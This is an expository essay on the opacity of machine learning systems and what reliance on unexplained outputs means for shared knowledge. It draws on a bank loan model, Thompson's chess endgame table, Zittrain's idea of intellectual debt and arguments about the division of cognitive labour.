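# Depending on AI systems that nobody can explain, and what it does to shared knowledge

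## What opacity is, and who depends on whom

Many computer systems now produce forecasts, decisions and program code that their users cannot explain. Philosophers of science call this opacity. It is greatest in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers choose a general form for a program, then run a procedure that adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit a large stock of past examples. The engineers do not write the program's rules themselves. The results are often very good, but nobody can say why. Philosophers, lawyers, software engineers and financial regulators have asked whether this matters, and to whom.

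In an ordinary case, a man applies to his bank for a loan. A clerk types his income, date of birth and home address into a form, a risk model returns the number 0.794, and the bank turns him down. Tomsett and colleagues used a case of this sort in *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) to distinguish the different people involved with a machine learning system. The philosopher Carlos Zednik used the same case in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) and asked what each of these people would have to know.

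The clerk can explain the form. She knows to enter the date of birth year first and to pass on the figure labelled "risk." In *Interpretable to Whom?*, more senior employees have already set the rule for turning scores into decisions, and the clerk only tells the customer the result. The applicant knows his own finances better than anyone at the bank, but he doesn't know which parts of them counted. The engineer who keeps the bank's model running can tell him what data goes into it, when the bank last updated it and how often its past scores turned out right.

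Whether the engineer can say more depends a good deal on where the model came from. In the survey behind the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 46% of the firms that used AI or planned to use it said they only partly understood their AI technologies, while 34% said they understood them completely. The Bank attributed the partial understanding largely to the use of models from outside suppliers.

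The developer at the supplier picked the type of model, the training procedure and the collection of old loans. She can rerun the calculation and get 0.794 again, but she did not pick the internal numbers that produced it. If the applicant asked her why he got 0.794 and not 0.4, she would have to investigate. Zednik points out that developers are often the first to ask for better explanations of their own systems.

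### Opaque to whom, and when

The usual definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations in science. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), he calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". He leaves the phrase rather open. Zednik counts an element as relevant if the person could cite it to explain some other step or the final output.

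So whether a machine is opaque depends on the person. The date format is opaque to the applicant but not to the clerk. Opacity can also be temporary, since an engineer may understand more of the machine after reading the supplier's documentation.

Taken literally, the definition is very strict, since hardly anyone knows everything relevant about a refrigerator. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026) applied a narrower version to large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), based on whether the decision-maker or another responsible person can survey the steps in good time. A reader still complained that the idea was too strict, citing mountain bikes and pasteurised milk among his examples, and Schliesser replied that it depends on circumstances. That seems right, and it suggests calling a system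 opaque to a person who does not know the facts about how it works that matter for judging its output. A cook can judge a refrigerator by feeling the milk bottle, but the applicant cannot judge 0.794 by looking at it.

Humphreys also defines a stronger notion, essential opacity, for processes whose relevant elements a person could not possibly know, given the sort of being a person is. Zednik takes "possibly" to refer to practical limits on time, money and computing power, so better tools could make fewer processes essentially opaque. Humphreys thinks most computational science is essentially opaque to humans because the calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand.

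Scientists have long worked under a division of cognitive labour, in which different people understand different things and rely on one another for the rest. Humphreys grants that opacity in computing resembles this, but he holds that its sources are very different. In a big laboratory, one can at least hope that the members together understand the whole experiment, whereas a simulation may have a part that nobody understands.

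### Secrecy, training and complexity

Humphreys was interested in the limits of the human mind, but people also fail to understand computer systems for more ordinary reasons. Jenna Burrell's influential 2016 paper, *How the machine "thinks"*, separated three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, as when the supplier treats the model as a trade secret or the bank hides its cut-off score so that applicants cannot embellish their answers. The second is lack of training, since most applicants cannot read code. The third is the complexity of the learned model, whose steps are not of a size or kind that people can follow. Burrell never defines opacity itself, which *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* calls somewhat annoying, but complexity in her sense is a variant of what Humphreys had in mind.

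A court, a regulator or a well-drafted contract can remove secrecy by requiring disclosure of the file. Teaching can remove lack of training, at least for people willing to take a course. Disclosure and teaching are each of limited use alone, because an applicant needs both the file and the training to understand it, and neither removes complexity.

The three obstacles therefore affect the people in the loan case differently. The applicant faces all three. The bank's engineer has the training but may still face the supplier's secrecy. The developer has both the training and the file, so she faces only complexity, which makes hers the hard case.

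### Every number visible, and still no explanation

Someone could see the whole of a program and still not know why it does what it does. Suppose the risk model is a small neural network and the supplier publishes all of it. The network takes in 50 facts about an applicant and passes them to a layer of 200 units. These feed a second layer of 200, which feeds a single unit that gives the score. Each unit multiplies each value it receives by a separate number, called a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. Units in the two middle layers pass on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. The network has 50,200 weights and 401 constants in all. Anyone with a spreadsheet could work through the calculation in a week and arrive at the score of 0.794.

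Anyone with access to the model can inspect its numbers, but nothing indicates what each one represents. Training adjusted all 50,601 of them, a little at a time, in whatever direction reduced the error on old loans. Nobody wrote a rule that debts above a certain share of income raise the risk. A single weight also means little on its own, because its effect depends on the applicant. If a unit outputs zero for one applicant, its outgoing weights don't affect his score, though the same weights may determine his neighbour's, so an extra £200 a month could lower one person's score and raise another's.

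Zednik adds that many networks come to represent fairly abstract properties of their training data that do not map neatly onto individual weights. Suppose an examiner wants to know whether the model has, in effect, learned to identify people born abroad. The answer, if there is one, lies in a pattern across thousands of weights, and the examiner will not find it by reading them one at a time. A list of every multiplication would fully describe how the model produced the score but explain almost nothing. LLMs have billions of weights, and Schliesser observes that neither their users nor their engineers can survey the steps to an output in real time, and perhaps not always afterwards.

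Real lenders often use models other than neural networks. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, the most common type of model, at 32% of reported uses, was gradient boosting, which adds together the results of many small decision trees. A person can read any one of the trees but can't easily follow the sum of several hundred. The same survey found that 81% of firms using AI applied some explainability method, most often one that estimates how much each input contributed to the prediction. Such a method might help the applicant by showing that his debts counted most against him, but it doesn't show why the model links debts of that kind to default, or whether the link is sound.

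### Correct, justified, explained, understood

Arguments about opacity tend to run together four things that a bank can have separately.

An output is correct if it matches the facts. This is hard to check when the bank refuses a loan, because nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. For the loans the bank does make, someone can later count the defaults. If the scores are probabilities of default, about one in ten of the borrowers who scored near 0.1 should have defaulted.

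An output is justified if the bank has good grounds for relying on it. A long record of accurate scores on similar loans looks like such a ground, and the bank can collect one without knowing how the model works inside. A justified output can still be wrong, since even a well-tested model will misjudge some people. A model can also reach correct outputs on bad grounds. Zednik retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that used the weather to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones in photographs, because the friendly tanks all stood in sunshine. A loan model that tied high risk to a foreign place of birth might likewise do well on old loans, and an examiner could not tell from its record alone that it discriminates.

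An explanation is an account that a person can follow, check and dispute of why the system gave the output, or of why the output is true. "Your repayments take half your income, and that pushed the score up" is about the model, while "People with repayments like yours default because one missed pay packet leaves them with nothing" is about borrowers. An explanation can also show that the output was wrong. If the clerk typed the date of birth day first, and the model used an age of about 1,700 years as a result, that may explain the refusal completely and show that it was a mistake.

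Whether an explanation can be followed also depends on the person receiving it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, considers it good practice for firms to make sure they can explain decisions. But the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA found some firms had assumed their AI outputs were clear without testing whether different groups of consumers understood them.

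Finally, someone can understand the subject itself, which here is why people fail to repay loans. That person can say something about what will happen when interest rates rise or a town's main employer closes, even if the old loans contain no such case. A good loan officer could have this understanding without any model, while a bank could own an excellent model that comes with a neat explanation for every score and still employ nobody who understands why people default. The worry about shared knowledge is mostly about explanation and understanding. Jonathan Zittrain assumes that the answers work when he uses the phrase "intellectual debt" for relying on them before anyone knows why they do.

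### How many people are in the applicant's position

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely depending on which firms are surveyed. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey from early 2025 in which 16% of firms across the economy had adopted AI, and 21% in finance and real estate. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the Bank of England and the FCA found in October 2026 that 86% of 196 responding financial firms had done so, up from 75% in 2024. The gap is partly due to the later date, but probably mostly due to the sample. Larger firms adopt AI at more than twice the rate of small ones, and the Bank's respondents changed between surveys and do not represent the whole sector.

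Firms can also use AI without letting it decide. Only 2% of respondents to the 2026 survey had deployed AI agents with broad autonomy, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Outside suppliers accounted for 53% of the systems that firms rated most consequential, which is more relevant to the loan case.

Many bankers seem fairly relaxed about opacity. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 63% of 300 banking leaders surveyed in 31 countries said they would use a model with little or no transparency if it performed better than an explainable one. The figure calls for some caution because SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI products to banks, sponsored the research (EconoTimes, *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance*, 2026). Customers are using AI too. Among 18- to 40-year-olds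 who are fairly new to investing, 80% have turned to AI for help with it, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

When nobody from the clerk to the developer can explain an output like 0.794, the applicant loses his means of disputing the refusal, and the engineer loses a way of finding the fault when the scores go wrong. Schliesser argues that the loss reaches well beyond the bank, because organisations that build LLMs into their procedures will learn less from their own failures. After an air crash, investigators work backwards from the flight recorder and the wreckage to the cause, which makes later aircraft safer, but LLMs have no equivalent recorder. His view may be too gloomy. One of his readers replied that the written reasoning some models produce often shows why they did something strange, though without any guarantee. It is harder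 to settle whether a whole society also loses a common stock of explanations that its members could teach one another and argue over, and how much of that stock they ever had.

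## The view that unexplained answers are a debt

The fear of losing that common stock is much older than machine learning. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote a simple program called ELIZA that held typed conversations, and he was startled by how readily people confided in it. He came to worry about larger programs too. Weizenbaum (1975) described a programmer who cannot change one part of his program without breaking another, because it has grown into an "amorphous collection of processes" that work together more or less by luck.

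Weizenbaum wrote in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), in a passage Nicholas Carr quotes on Edge, that a computer can become so entangled with an organisation that nobody can take it out "without fatally impairing the whole structure". So an organisation may go on depending on a program long after the last person who understood it has left.

David Berry's *The Limits of Computation* quotes Weizenbaum's view that even huge systems can be comprehensible if they are models of "very robust theories". Weizenbaum thought that without a theory, people have nothing to agree or disagree with, and so no basis for challenging the output. His student Rosenberg (1980) added in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* that people who cannot check a system must either redo its work themselves or accept the results on trust.

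### A perfect table of chess moves

Weizenbaum wanted to keep computers out of some decisions, such as court judgments, while Donald Michie, a machine intelligence researcher in Edinburgh, wanted to build computers that could explain their reasoning. They debated on television in 1984, and the columnist Tebbutt (1984) wrote in *Good Data Going Bad* that Michie looked "immensely smug" and Weizenbaum looked defeated. But Michie was as alarmed as Weizenbaum by machines that nobody understands, and his main evidence was a chess program.

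Michie and Johnston (1984), in *The Creative Computer*, describe how Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented the program at a computing conference in Toronto in 1977. It played only one chess ending, king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen can win from almost every starting position, and chess masters expect to do so against any human opponent.

Thompson had the computer work out the best move in every possible position beforehand. Four pieces can stand on 64 squares in 64 × 64 × 64 × 64 ways, or about 16.8 million. This number doubles because either side may be about to move. But a board without pawns is effectively the same when rotated or reflected, so about eight positions count as one, which leaves roughly four million. Michie gave that figure in 1977, in a passage that van Emden and Vellino reproduce in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*. ChessBase's *Perfect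 endgame play* gives 1.9 million, probably because it counts the positions for only one side to move.

In outline, the calculation runs backwards from the end of the game. The computer starts with positions that the queen's side has already won, such as checkmates, and labels them 0. It then finds every position in which the queen's side can reach one of these in a single move, and labels it 1. Next, it finds the positions in which the rook's side must move and every legal move leads to a position labelled 1. It labels these 2, since the defender loses whatever he does.

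The computer keeps alternating in this way. The attacker needs only one winning move, so his position gets a label one higher than the lowest label he can reach. The defender loses only if all his moves lose, so his position gets a label one higher than the highest label he can reach. When a pass through the positions adds no new labels, the queen's side can't force a win from any position that is still unlabelled.

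To defend, the program looks up the positions it can move to and picks the one with the highest number, without any search or judgement. ChessBase puts the longest win at 61 moves, presumably counting each player's turn separately.

Thompson invited two International Masters at the conference to play the queen's side: Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion. They had a winning position at every point in every game but failed to win, even after many attempts. Players learn never to separate the king from the rook in this ending, because the rook needs the king's protection. Thompson's program repeatedly separated them, each time because some narrow line of play delayed defeat the longest.

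Other strong players fared no better. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* recalls a tournament in New Jersey at which top players called the win "quite easy" and then could not do it. Walter Browne, three times United States champion, lost a $100 bet. (*Chess endgame statistics* dates his attempt to 1978, ChessBase to the early 1980s.)

Berliner and Day wanted to know what strategy the program was following, but they could get an explanation from neither the program nor Thompson. Michie and Johnston write that the answer in every case was "It's in the table." They compare this to Socrates' complaint, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, that a reader who questions a written text only gets the same words back.

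The labels arguably do supply a reason of sorts. This move is best because it leads to a position labelled 41, while the alternatives lead to 23 or less, and anyone with enough patience could check that. But the masters wanted a rule they could use in the next position, such as "drive the enemy king to the edge of the board", and the four million labels don't include any.

In some ways the table is a better example than the bank's loan model. A loan model may be wrong, and its supplier may hide how it works. Thompson's program had no learned weights or commercial secrets, and its author was standing beside it. The way the table was built guaranteed that every answer was correct, but nobody present could say what principle the moves followed.

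Strong players did eventually find some explanations for this ending, but they had to work for them. According to *Mark Rubery Chess*, Browne prepared for a rematch and won, capturing the rook on move 50, just in time to avoid a draw under the fifty-move rule. The grandmaster John Nunn later described a "third-rank defence", in which the defender just moves the rook along one row, and the attacker makes progress by moving the queen away from what looks like its best square.

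### The human window

Michie and Johnston traced the trouble to the balance between memory and calculation. Thompson's program used a great deal of memory and almost no calculation. A programmer could do the opposite with a short program that contains only the rules of chess and follows every line of play to the end. If a player asked for its reasons, that program could print every position it had considered, which might be a million. Michie and Johnston estimated that a person makes about 18 mental discriminations a second and holds about seven items in short-term memory. Even at one discrimination per position, reading the printout would take more than 15 hours, and the reader would forget the early positions long before finishing.

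Michie's "human window" is the range of methods between these extremes that people can both follow and carry out. As van Emden and Vellino explain it, a person can follow the short program, since it consists of the rules of chess and the principle that what is good for one player is bad for the other, but can't carry it out in their head. Anyone could carry out the table method from a printed copy laid out like a telephone directory, but nobody could tell from the entries why a move was good.

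They describe two kinds of program that pass both tests, at least roughly. One groups positions by features a player would recognise and gives a move for each group. The other splits the ending into stages, each with its own goal, and searches only as far as the next goal. Either could give a player a usable reason. The loan model from the previous section does badly on both tests.

Michie cared about this because people have to supervise machines. Suppose an air traffic system suddenly sends a batch of East Coast flights to Dallas. Its two supervisors must decide whether it has broken down or found something clever, like separating the king from the rook. If they can't ask it for reasons, they have to guess, and a wrong guess either way could be serious.

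Something like this happened at a Dutch steelworks. In 1975 Estel Hoogovens opened an automated mill that rolled hot slabs into thin sheet, and output fell. According to van Emden and Vellino, the operators could not understand how the computer controlled the line and were tempted to interfere when it was running properly. They learned to stand back, and then failed to step in when they were needed. Michie and Johnston report that the new design also enclosed the steel, so the operators couldn't see what they were supposed to be controlling. This makes the case slightly weaker evidence for Michie's view.

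From such cases the two writers forecast that if engineers went on building computers for performance alone, the machines of the 1990s would become "uncontrollable and demoralizing", and a society that depended on them would face a monstrous crisis. In 1996 Muggleton and Michie, in *Machine intelligibility and the duality principle*, were still warning that dependence on networked software "threatens severe breakdowns" unless engineers made intelligibility a priority. The forecast was wrong about the date and probably about the scale. The supervisors' problem doesn't depend on the forecast, though, and it gets worse as the machine improves, because more of its strange moves will be right.

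Michie and Johnston did not require every program to fit the window. They thought a manager had little reason to examine a scheduling program that did the job better than he could. For complex or responsible work, though, they were willing to give up some performance for transparency, because computers, unlike people, keep getting cheaper. They were betting that buyers would want the same, but the bankers in the previous section would choose the better model over the explainable one.

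### Answers first, explanations later

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, described unexplained answers as a debt in 2019. He starts with modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake. According to its leaflet, how it does so is unknown. Drug companies have long worked by trial and error, testing a substance on mice, then on people, and selling it if it helps and does no obvious harm. Aspirin dates from 1897, but nobody explained how it works until 1995.

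Zittrain uses "intellectual debt" to mean benefiting from something now and putting off the explanation. He thinks this is often worth doing, and that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. But he is concerned that machine learning extends the methods of drug discovery to almost every other field.

Zittrain distinguishes this debt from technical debt, the engineers' term for quick fixes that make a system harder to maintain later. In 2012 the Royal Bank of Scotland applied a routine patch to its payment software, and millions of customers could not withdraw money or make payments. One man spent a weekend in jail because he couldn't post bail. The bank took days to find out what had gone wrong, but it could find out because somebody had written each piece of the software for a reason, and a patient enough programmer could work out that reason. By contrast,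 Zittrain says, nobody knows how a trained model produces its answers, including the people who made it.

Zittrain expects unusual inputs to cause trouble first. MIT undergraduates altered the pixels of a cat photograph so slightly that it looked the same to people, but Google's image recogniser classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. They also painted a 3D-printed turtle so that Google's system labelled it a rifle from every angle. Similar tricks work on systems that judge whether a skin lesion is malignant, and a dishonest clinic might use them to claim insurance payments. Zittrain argues that a recogniser with some theory of whiskers and ears would be harder to fool, or would at least fail in ways people could anticipate.

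A long run of correct answers offers little protection here. Zittrain gives the example of a chicken that expects the farmer to bring feed every day because he always has. He fears that engineers will build machine learning into larger systems as builders once put asbestos into walls, and then forget where it is. The comparison is a good one because a fault might be hard to fix even if it is easy to describe. Somebody has to find every place where the faulty component was used, and by then other things depend on it. There may also be nobody left who can check the answers, if the people who used to make the judgements have moved on to other work.

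The number of combinations is another problem. When doctors prescribe many drugs whose mechanisms they don't know, they can only find out which ones react badly together by testing them. Twenty drugs make 190 pairs, but more than a million combinations of two or more. Zittrain says that in practice people discover the harmful combinations after the drugs are on sale. He expects machine learning systems to affect one another in the same way, since each will take in data that others have produced.

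His example is a used book about fly genetics. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found that the cheapest copy on Amazon cost just over $1.7 million and the next cheapest $2.1 million. The prices rose every day. Eisen worked out that Seller A always charged 0.9983 times Seller B's price, to be slightly cheaper. Seller B always charged 1.27059 times Seller A's price, presumably because B didn't own the book and would have to buy A's copy if anyone ordered it.

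Each rule is sensible enough, but a full round multiplies A's price by both numbers:

0.9983 × 1.27059 = 1.26843

The price goes up by nearly 27% each round. If A starts at $100, B sets its price at $127.06 and A then moves to $126.84. A's next three prices are $160.89, $204.08 and $258.86. A's price reaches about $1,078 after ten rounds and passes $1.7 million on the forty-first, or after about six weeks at one round a day. The prices would have stayed the same or fallen if B had added no more than 0.17%, because A's discount would then have cancelled the markup.

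Zittrain grants that the sellers surely used no sophisticated machine learning. This weakens the example in one way, since Eisen could explain the loop after looking at a few days' prices. Neither seller's rule was opaque, and the loop arose because no one was watching the two rules together. But if each seller had used a trained model that took in hundreds of facts about the market, Eisen might have found no constant ratio, and the sellers might not have known which of them to blame.

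The "flash crash" of 2010, in which algorithmic trading wiped more than $1 trillion from the main American share indices for 36 minutes, also provides little evidence about machine learning as such. It shows how quickly automated traders can disrupt one another. Technical debt usually has an owner, but Zittrain argues that the debt from unexplained answers can build up in the gaps between systems, where no company is responsible for it.

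Zittrain thinks the most profound danger is to research itself. Companies such as Google and Facebook often hold the best data, and they may be happy with answers that lack a theory. If they also keep the answers to themselves, academics won't know what there is to explain. Public funders may then start to prefer predictions too. Zittrain cites a researcher who studies how proteins fold into their shapes, and who wondered what it meant to be a scientist after a machine learning model had done so well at that problem. The researcher complained that his field gave far less prestige to conceptual papers than to very large data sets.

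A field without theories may also become unable to tell real answers from coincidences. With enough data, some things will match by chance. Maine's divorce rate and American margarine consumption, for example, have tracked each other almost perfectly. People are unlikely to believe that margarine causes divorce, but only because they have some idea of what does. They may have no such idea to help them judge a pattern across thousands of variables.

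Zittrain wants society to keep a balance sheet of these debts, so that researchers know which unexplained answers to explain. Otherwise, he imagines, people will need their own machines to deal with everyone else's. An insurer's model might change the price of a home policy by the minute, and the householder's own program would recommend staying in that day. Another program might recommend that a job applicant wear blue. Neither person would know why, but both might benefit from following the advice.

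### Courts, universities and the press

More recent writers worry less about the harm an unexplained answer may do later than about the institutions that accept it now. The law professors Hartzog and Silbey are the most severe, calling current AI systems a "death sentence" for civic institutions in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They argue that the courts, the universities and a free press work because the people inside them can take intellectual risks, question authority and change how things are done without losing public trust. In their view, AI systems erode expertise, short-circuit decisions and isolate people from one another.

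If a judge based a sentence on a risk score and gave no other reason, the defendant's lawyer would have no argument to answer, and the next court would have no reasoning to follow or reject. If the court kept sentencing this way for years, it would produce very little law to guide later cases.

Calling this a death sentence is a much stronger claim than calling it a debt, and it only follows if institutions let the output replace the argument. So far most seem cautious about that, at least formally. In the 2026 survey of British financial firms, hardly any had deployed AI agents with broad autonomy. But a human can be formally in charge and still be a tired official who approves every recommendation.

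Tshilidzi Marwala makes a more measured case in *Rational Opacity* (United Nations University, 2026). He borrows the economist Herbert Simon's idea that limited information and limited mental capacity restrict human decisions. Marwala says AI loosens those limits but usually gives people an answer without the reasoning. When nobody can explain why a system refused someone a loan, a welfare benefit or parole, that person has no meaningful way to appeal.

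Marwala concedes that government was always opaque and that AI replaces one kind of opacity with another, but he thinks the new kind is worse. A persistent citizen can question a flawed official and perhaps get the decision overturned, whereas an algorithm may make millions of decisions a day while the means of redress lag far behind.

He goes a little too far in saying that appeal becomes meaningless. If the clerk in the loan case mistyped the applicant's date of birth, the bank can correct it and run the model again without anyone explaining the model. But the applicant can't argue that the model is wrong about people like him. For Marwala that would be an injustice even if the model were as accurate as possible, because those who hold power should have to answer to the people it affects. This complaint differs from Zittrain's because the debt Zittrain describes might never cause harm,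 while the applicant is left without reasons as soon as the bank turns him down.

### Who is the creditor?

An unexplained answer differs from an ordinary debt, which has a lender, an amount and usually a due date. People benefit from modafinil without owing a lender, and nobody will demand the missing explanation. Zittrain says that debt moves control from the borrower to the lender and from the future to the past, and he finds something similar in self-driving cars. If an ordinary car's brakes fail, the driver has to decide in the moment whom to endanger, whereas the designers of a self-driving car may have decided years before.

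So the nearest thing to a creditor is whoever designs and runs the systems. They are odd creditors because they gain control but don't have the explanation themselves, and they can't simply forgive the debt. The borrower is also hard to identify. A bank may benefit from cheap, accurate scores for ten years, then leave a newly hired engineer to find out why they have gone wrong.

Pollution may be a better comparison than debt, since the people who benefit from unexplained answers are often not the people harmed by them. Michie and Johnston spoke of "complexity pollution", and Zittrain's asbestos comparison fits pollution better than debt. The choice of metaphor makes some practical difference, because a sensible borrower can decide how much to borrow, but few people would let a factory decide how much smoke its neighbours should breathe.

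Zittrain also takes up a suggestion by the philosopher David Weinberger that some things in nature may be predictable without being explainable in any simple way. Newton could put gravity into a short formula, but perhaps nobody will ever do that for the course of a complicated disease, although a computer with enough data could predict it quite well. If so, people who use the prediction haven't put off finding the theory, because there is none to find, and it seems odd to say they are in debt.

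Zittrain finds Weinberger's point about nature fascinating and doesn't try to refute it. He answers that people will soon outdo nature by building systems so complicated that nobody can understand them and only other AI systems can predict them. This is a reason to be careful about what people build, but it doesn't really address Weinberger's point, so some intellectual debts may not be debts at all.

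Thompson's table suggests that "no simple theory" is the wrong test. The rules of chess are a simple theory of king and queen against king and rook, since they fit on a page and determine all four million entries, but knowing them did not help the masters Berliner and Day. They lacked an account short enough to remember and quick enough to use at the board, even if it had exceptions. Browne and Nunn found parts of one. Similar partial explanations may be possible for many systems that will never have a neat formula, though nobody can tell in advance how much work they will take or how much of the system they will cover.

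Calling missing explanations a debt also suggests that society could once explain most of what it relied on. Zittrain's own drug examples make that doubtful. For most of the twentieth century nobody knew how aspirin worked, and few people who take it today could give the explanation found in 1995.

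## The view that no one has ever understood the whole

In his 1958 essay *I, Pencil*, Leonard Read, an American campaigner for free markets, claimed that nobody on earth knows how to make a pencil. The wood comes from cedars on the American west coast, the graphite from Ceylon, and the eraser partly from the oil of a plant in the Dutch East Indies. The loggers can't mine graphite, the miners can't mix the lacquer, and even the president of the pencil company knows only a small part of the process.

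Read wanted to show that markets can coordinate all these people with nobody in charge, but his example also works as a reply to Zittrain and Michie. If no one in 1958 could explain every step of making a pencil, people were relying on things they couldn't explain long before banks had loan models.

In *The Perils of Letting Machines into the Hive Mind* (Nautilus, 2017), the cognitive scientists Steven Sloman and Philip Fernbach go through an ordinary morning, from the alarm clock to the toilet to the coffee machine, and find nothing that the user fully understands. People get by because a division of cognitive labour lets them draw on what others know. Sloman and Fernbach also quote George Bernard Shaw, who doubted that even one person in a hundred could give the physical reasons for thinking the earth is round.

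*Nobody knows how the whole system works*, a February 2026 post on software engineer Lorin Hochstein's blog Surfing Complexity, collects several versions of this argument. The oldest comes from a 1994 book by Louis Bucciarelli, an engineering professor at MIT. At a conference on technological literacy, Bucciarelli heard a sociologist complain that fewer than one in five Americans knew how their telephone worked, and he began to worry about whether he knew himself. He could picture a diaphragm vibrating and driving a coil through a magnetic field. But he wondered whether the sociologist knew how the network routed a long-distance call, how it suppressed echoes, or what repair crews did at the top of a telephone pole. His list went on to include corporate finance and regulation, and by the end he doubted that anyone knew how their telephone worked.

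The length of the list is also a weakness. If finance and regulation are part of how a telephone works, then almost every object is too complex for anyone to understand in full, and we learn little about telephones from the claim.

Hochstein compares Bucciarelli's view with those of three people who had posted on LinkedIn. In his summary, the strategy writer Simon Wardley thinks it is dangerous to build things without understanding the mechanism underneath. Adam Jacob, a software entrepreneur, thinks AI is too useful to go away and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Bruce Perens, a veteran of the open-source software movement, thinks that what Wardley fears has in a sense already happened, because many programmers have mistaken ideas about how modern processors and operating systems work. Hochstein thinks all four are right in their own ways. He expects AI to make the situation worse,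 but says people have been in it for a long time.

The philosopher John Hardwig had made the argument more precise in his 1985 paper *Epistemic Dependence*. One of his examples was a physics article with 99 authors. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and many would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. Hardwig thought that either a physicist can know the result is true on evidence that only her colleagues have, or the group knows it but no individual member does. In both cases it can be rational to rely on experts without having their reasons, and a person who insisted on checking everything himself would probably end up with worse beliefs.

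In *Overcomplicated* (2016), the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman starts from a day in July 2015 when United Airlines grounded its planes, the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading and the *Wall Street Journal*'s website failed. He argues that technology outgrows its makers' understanding, even when they are careful, because they keep adding to old systems, connecting them to one another and writing exceptions for rare cases. He suggests that engineers study such systems as biologists study living things, by collecting odd behaviour and tinkering. This goes well beyond Read's example of the pencil, in which somebody understands each step, because a biologist may spend a career on an organ that nobody understands.

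### Somebody knew how each part worked

The software developer Tristan Isham has answered that at least somebody knew how each part worked. Several of Hochstein's readers made much the same reply. An unsigned comment, which links to one of Wardley's posts, describes an executive who never looks at code but relies on managers and developers who can read it, so "comprehension still remains in the chain". The commenter argues that if an LLM writes the code and nobody works out what it does, there is nobody to go back to who understands it.

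Another reader had worked on an early digital telephone switch in 1977. The programmers could not make sense of a century of odd signalling rules, so their employer borrowed a veteran telephone engineer called George. All day they went to his office and asked what happened next when one device sent another a particular sequence of signals. George thought about it or looked in his binders, and they put his answer into the code. George surely didn't understand the whole telephone system either, but he understood the part they were asking about.

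The two sides are mostly defending different claims. Read and Bucciarelli believe that no one person understands every part, while Wardley worries that there is a part no one understands.

Suppose a bank's loan system has three parts: a form, a scorecard that turns the form into a number, and a rule that turns the number into a decision. A developer wrote the scorecard by hand, assigning points for income and debts. Three people each understand a different part.

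| | Form | Scorecard | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | yes | no | no |
| Developer | no | yes | no |
| Manager | no | no | yes |

None of the three people understands every part, because every row contains a no. But at least one of them understands each part, since each column contains a yes. An applicant who disputes his score can therefore get an answer by asking each of them in turn.

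If nobody understands the scorecard, nobody understands the whole system, because a column of noes would put a no in every row. The reverse doesn't hold, since the table has a no in every row but no column made up entirely of noes. Someone who argues from the pencil to the loan model relies on that reverse inference, which the pencil example doesn't support.

Now the bank replaces the scorecard with the trained network described earlier. The developer can recalculate any score but can't explain why the network produced it. Her answer therefore changes from yes to no, and both sentences are now true.

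Whether anyone understands every part of the network depends on how finely one divides it. The developer understands every multiplication, so if each multiplication counts as a part, she understands every part. But the applicant wants to know whether the score is sound, and he can't learn that from the multiplications. The relevant part for judging the score is whatever the network has learned about borrowers. People can understand what some trained models have learned. For example, a computer might learn from old loans a decision tree small enough for the developer to read.

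Such a column can also arise without AI. People took aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it worked. If the developer resigns without leaving notes, nobody at the bank understands even the handwritten scorecard, and a software team that lets an LLM write code it never reads could end up in the same position without losing any staff. Perens is right that the problem is older than LLMs. But a patient successor could probably work out the reasons behind the handwritten scorecard, as with the Royal Bank of Scotland's payment software, while the network has no such reasons to find.

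### Feeling that one understands

People are not very good at noticing how little they understand. In *You Do Not Think Alone*, Sloman told Cook about an experiment in which the psychologist Frank Keil asked people how well they understood zippers, toilets and ballpoint pens. On average, they rated their understanding at the middle of a seven-point scale, but their ratings fell after they tried to explain in writing how the objects worked.

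Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb suspected that people were partly giving themselves credit for what others knew. They tested this in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016) with made-up scientific discoveries, such as a rock that glows without a light source. Volunteers read a brief description with no explanation of the phenomenon. Some read that scientists understood it and others that scientists did not, and everyone rated their own understanding from 1 to 7. Among the 69 people in the first experiment, ratings averaged 2.42 when scientists were said to understand the phenomenon and 1.79 when they were not, according to Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016).

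The second experiment, with 106 people, added a case in which scientists understood the phenomenon but could not share the explanation because it was a government secret. The averages were 1.93 when the explanation was available, 1.77 when it was secret and 1.63 when scientists had none. Sloman and Rabb conclude that the effect occurs only when people seem to have access to the explanation. "Only" may be slightly too strong, since the average for the secret case is about halfway between the other two. Still, the result suggests that an explanation a supplier keeps secret raises people's confidence less than one they could ask to see.

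The volunteers may have felt some pressure to claim that they understood what scientists understood, or they may have been rating how easy the phenomenon would be to understand. To check, Sloman and Rabb told some of the 244 people in a third experiment that such phenomena were simple and others that they were hard. Hearing that scientists understood raised the ratings just as much either way. In the fourth experiment, they shortened the descriptions and reminded 257 people that a description is not an explanation. The gap was smaller, but people still gave higher ratings when told that scientists understood, at 2.10 against 1.90.

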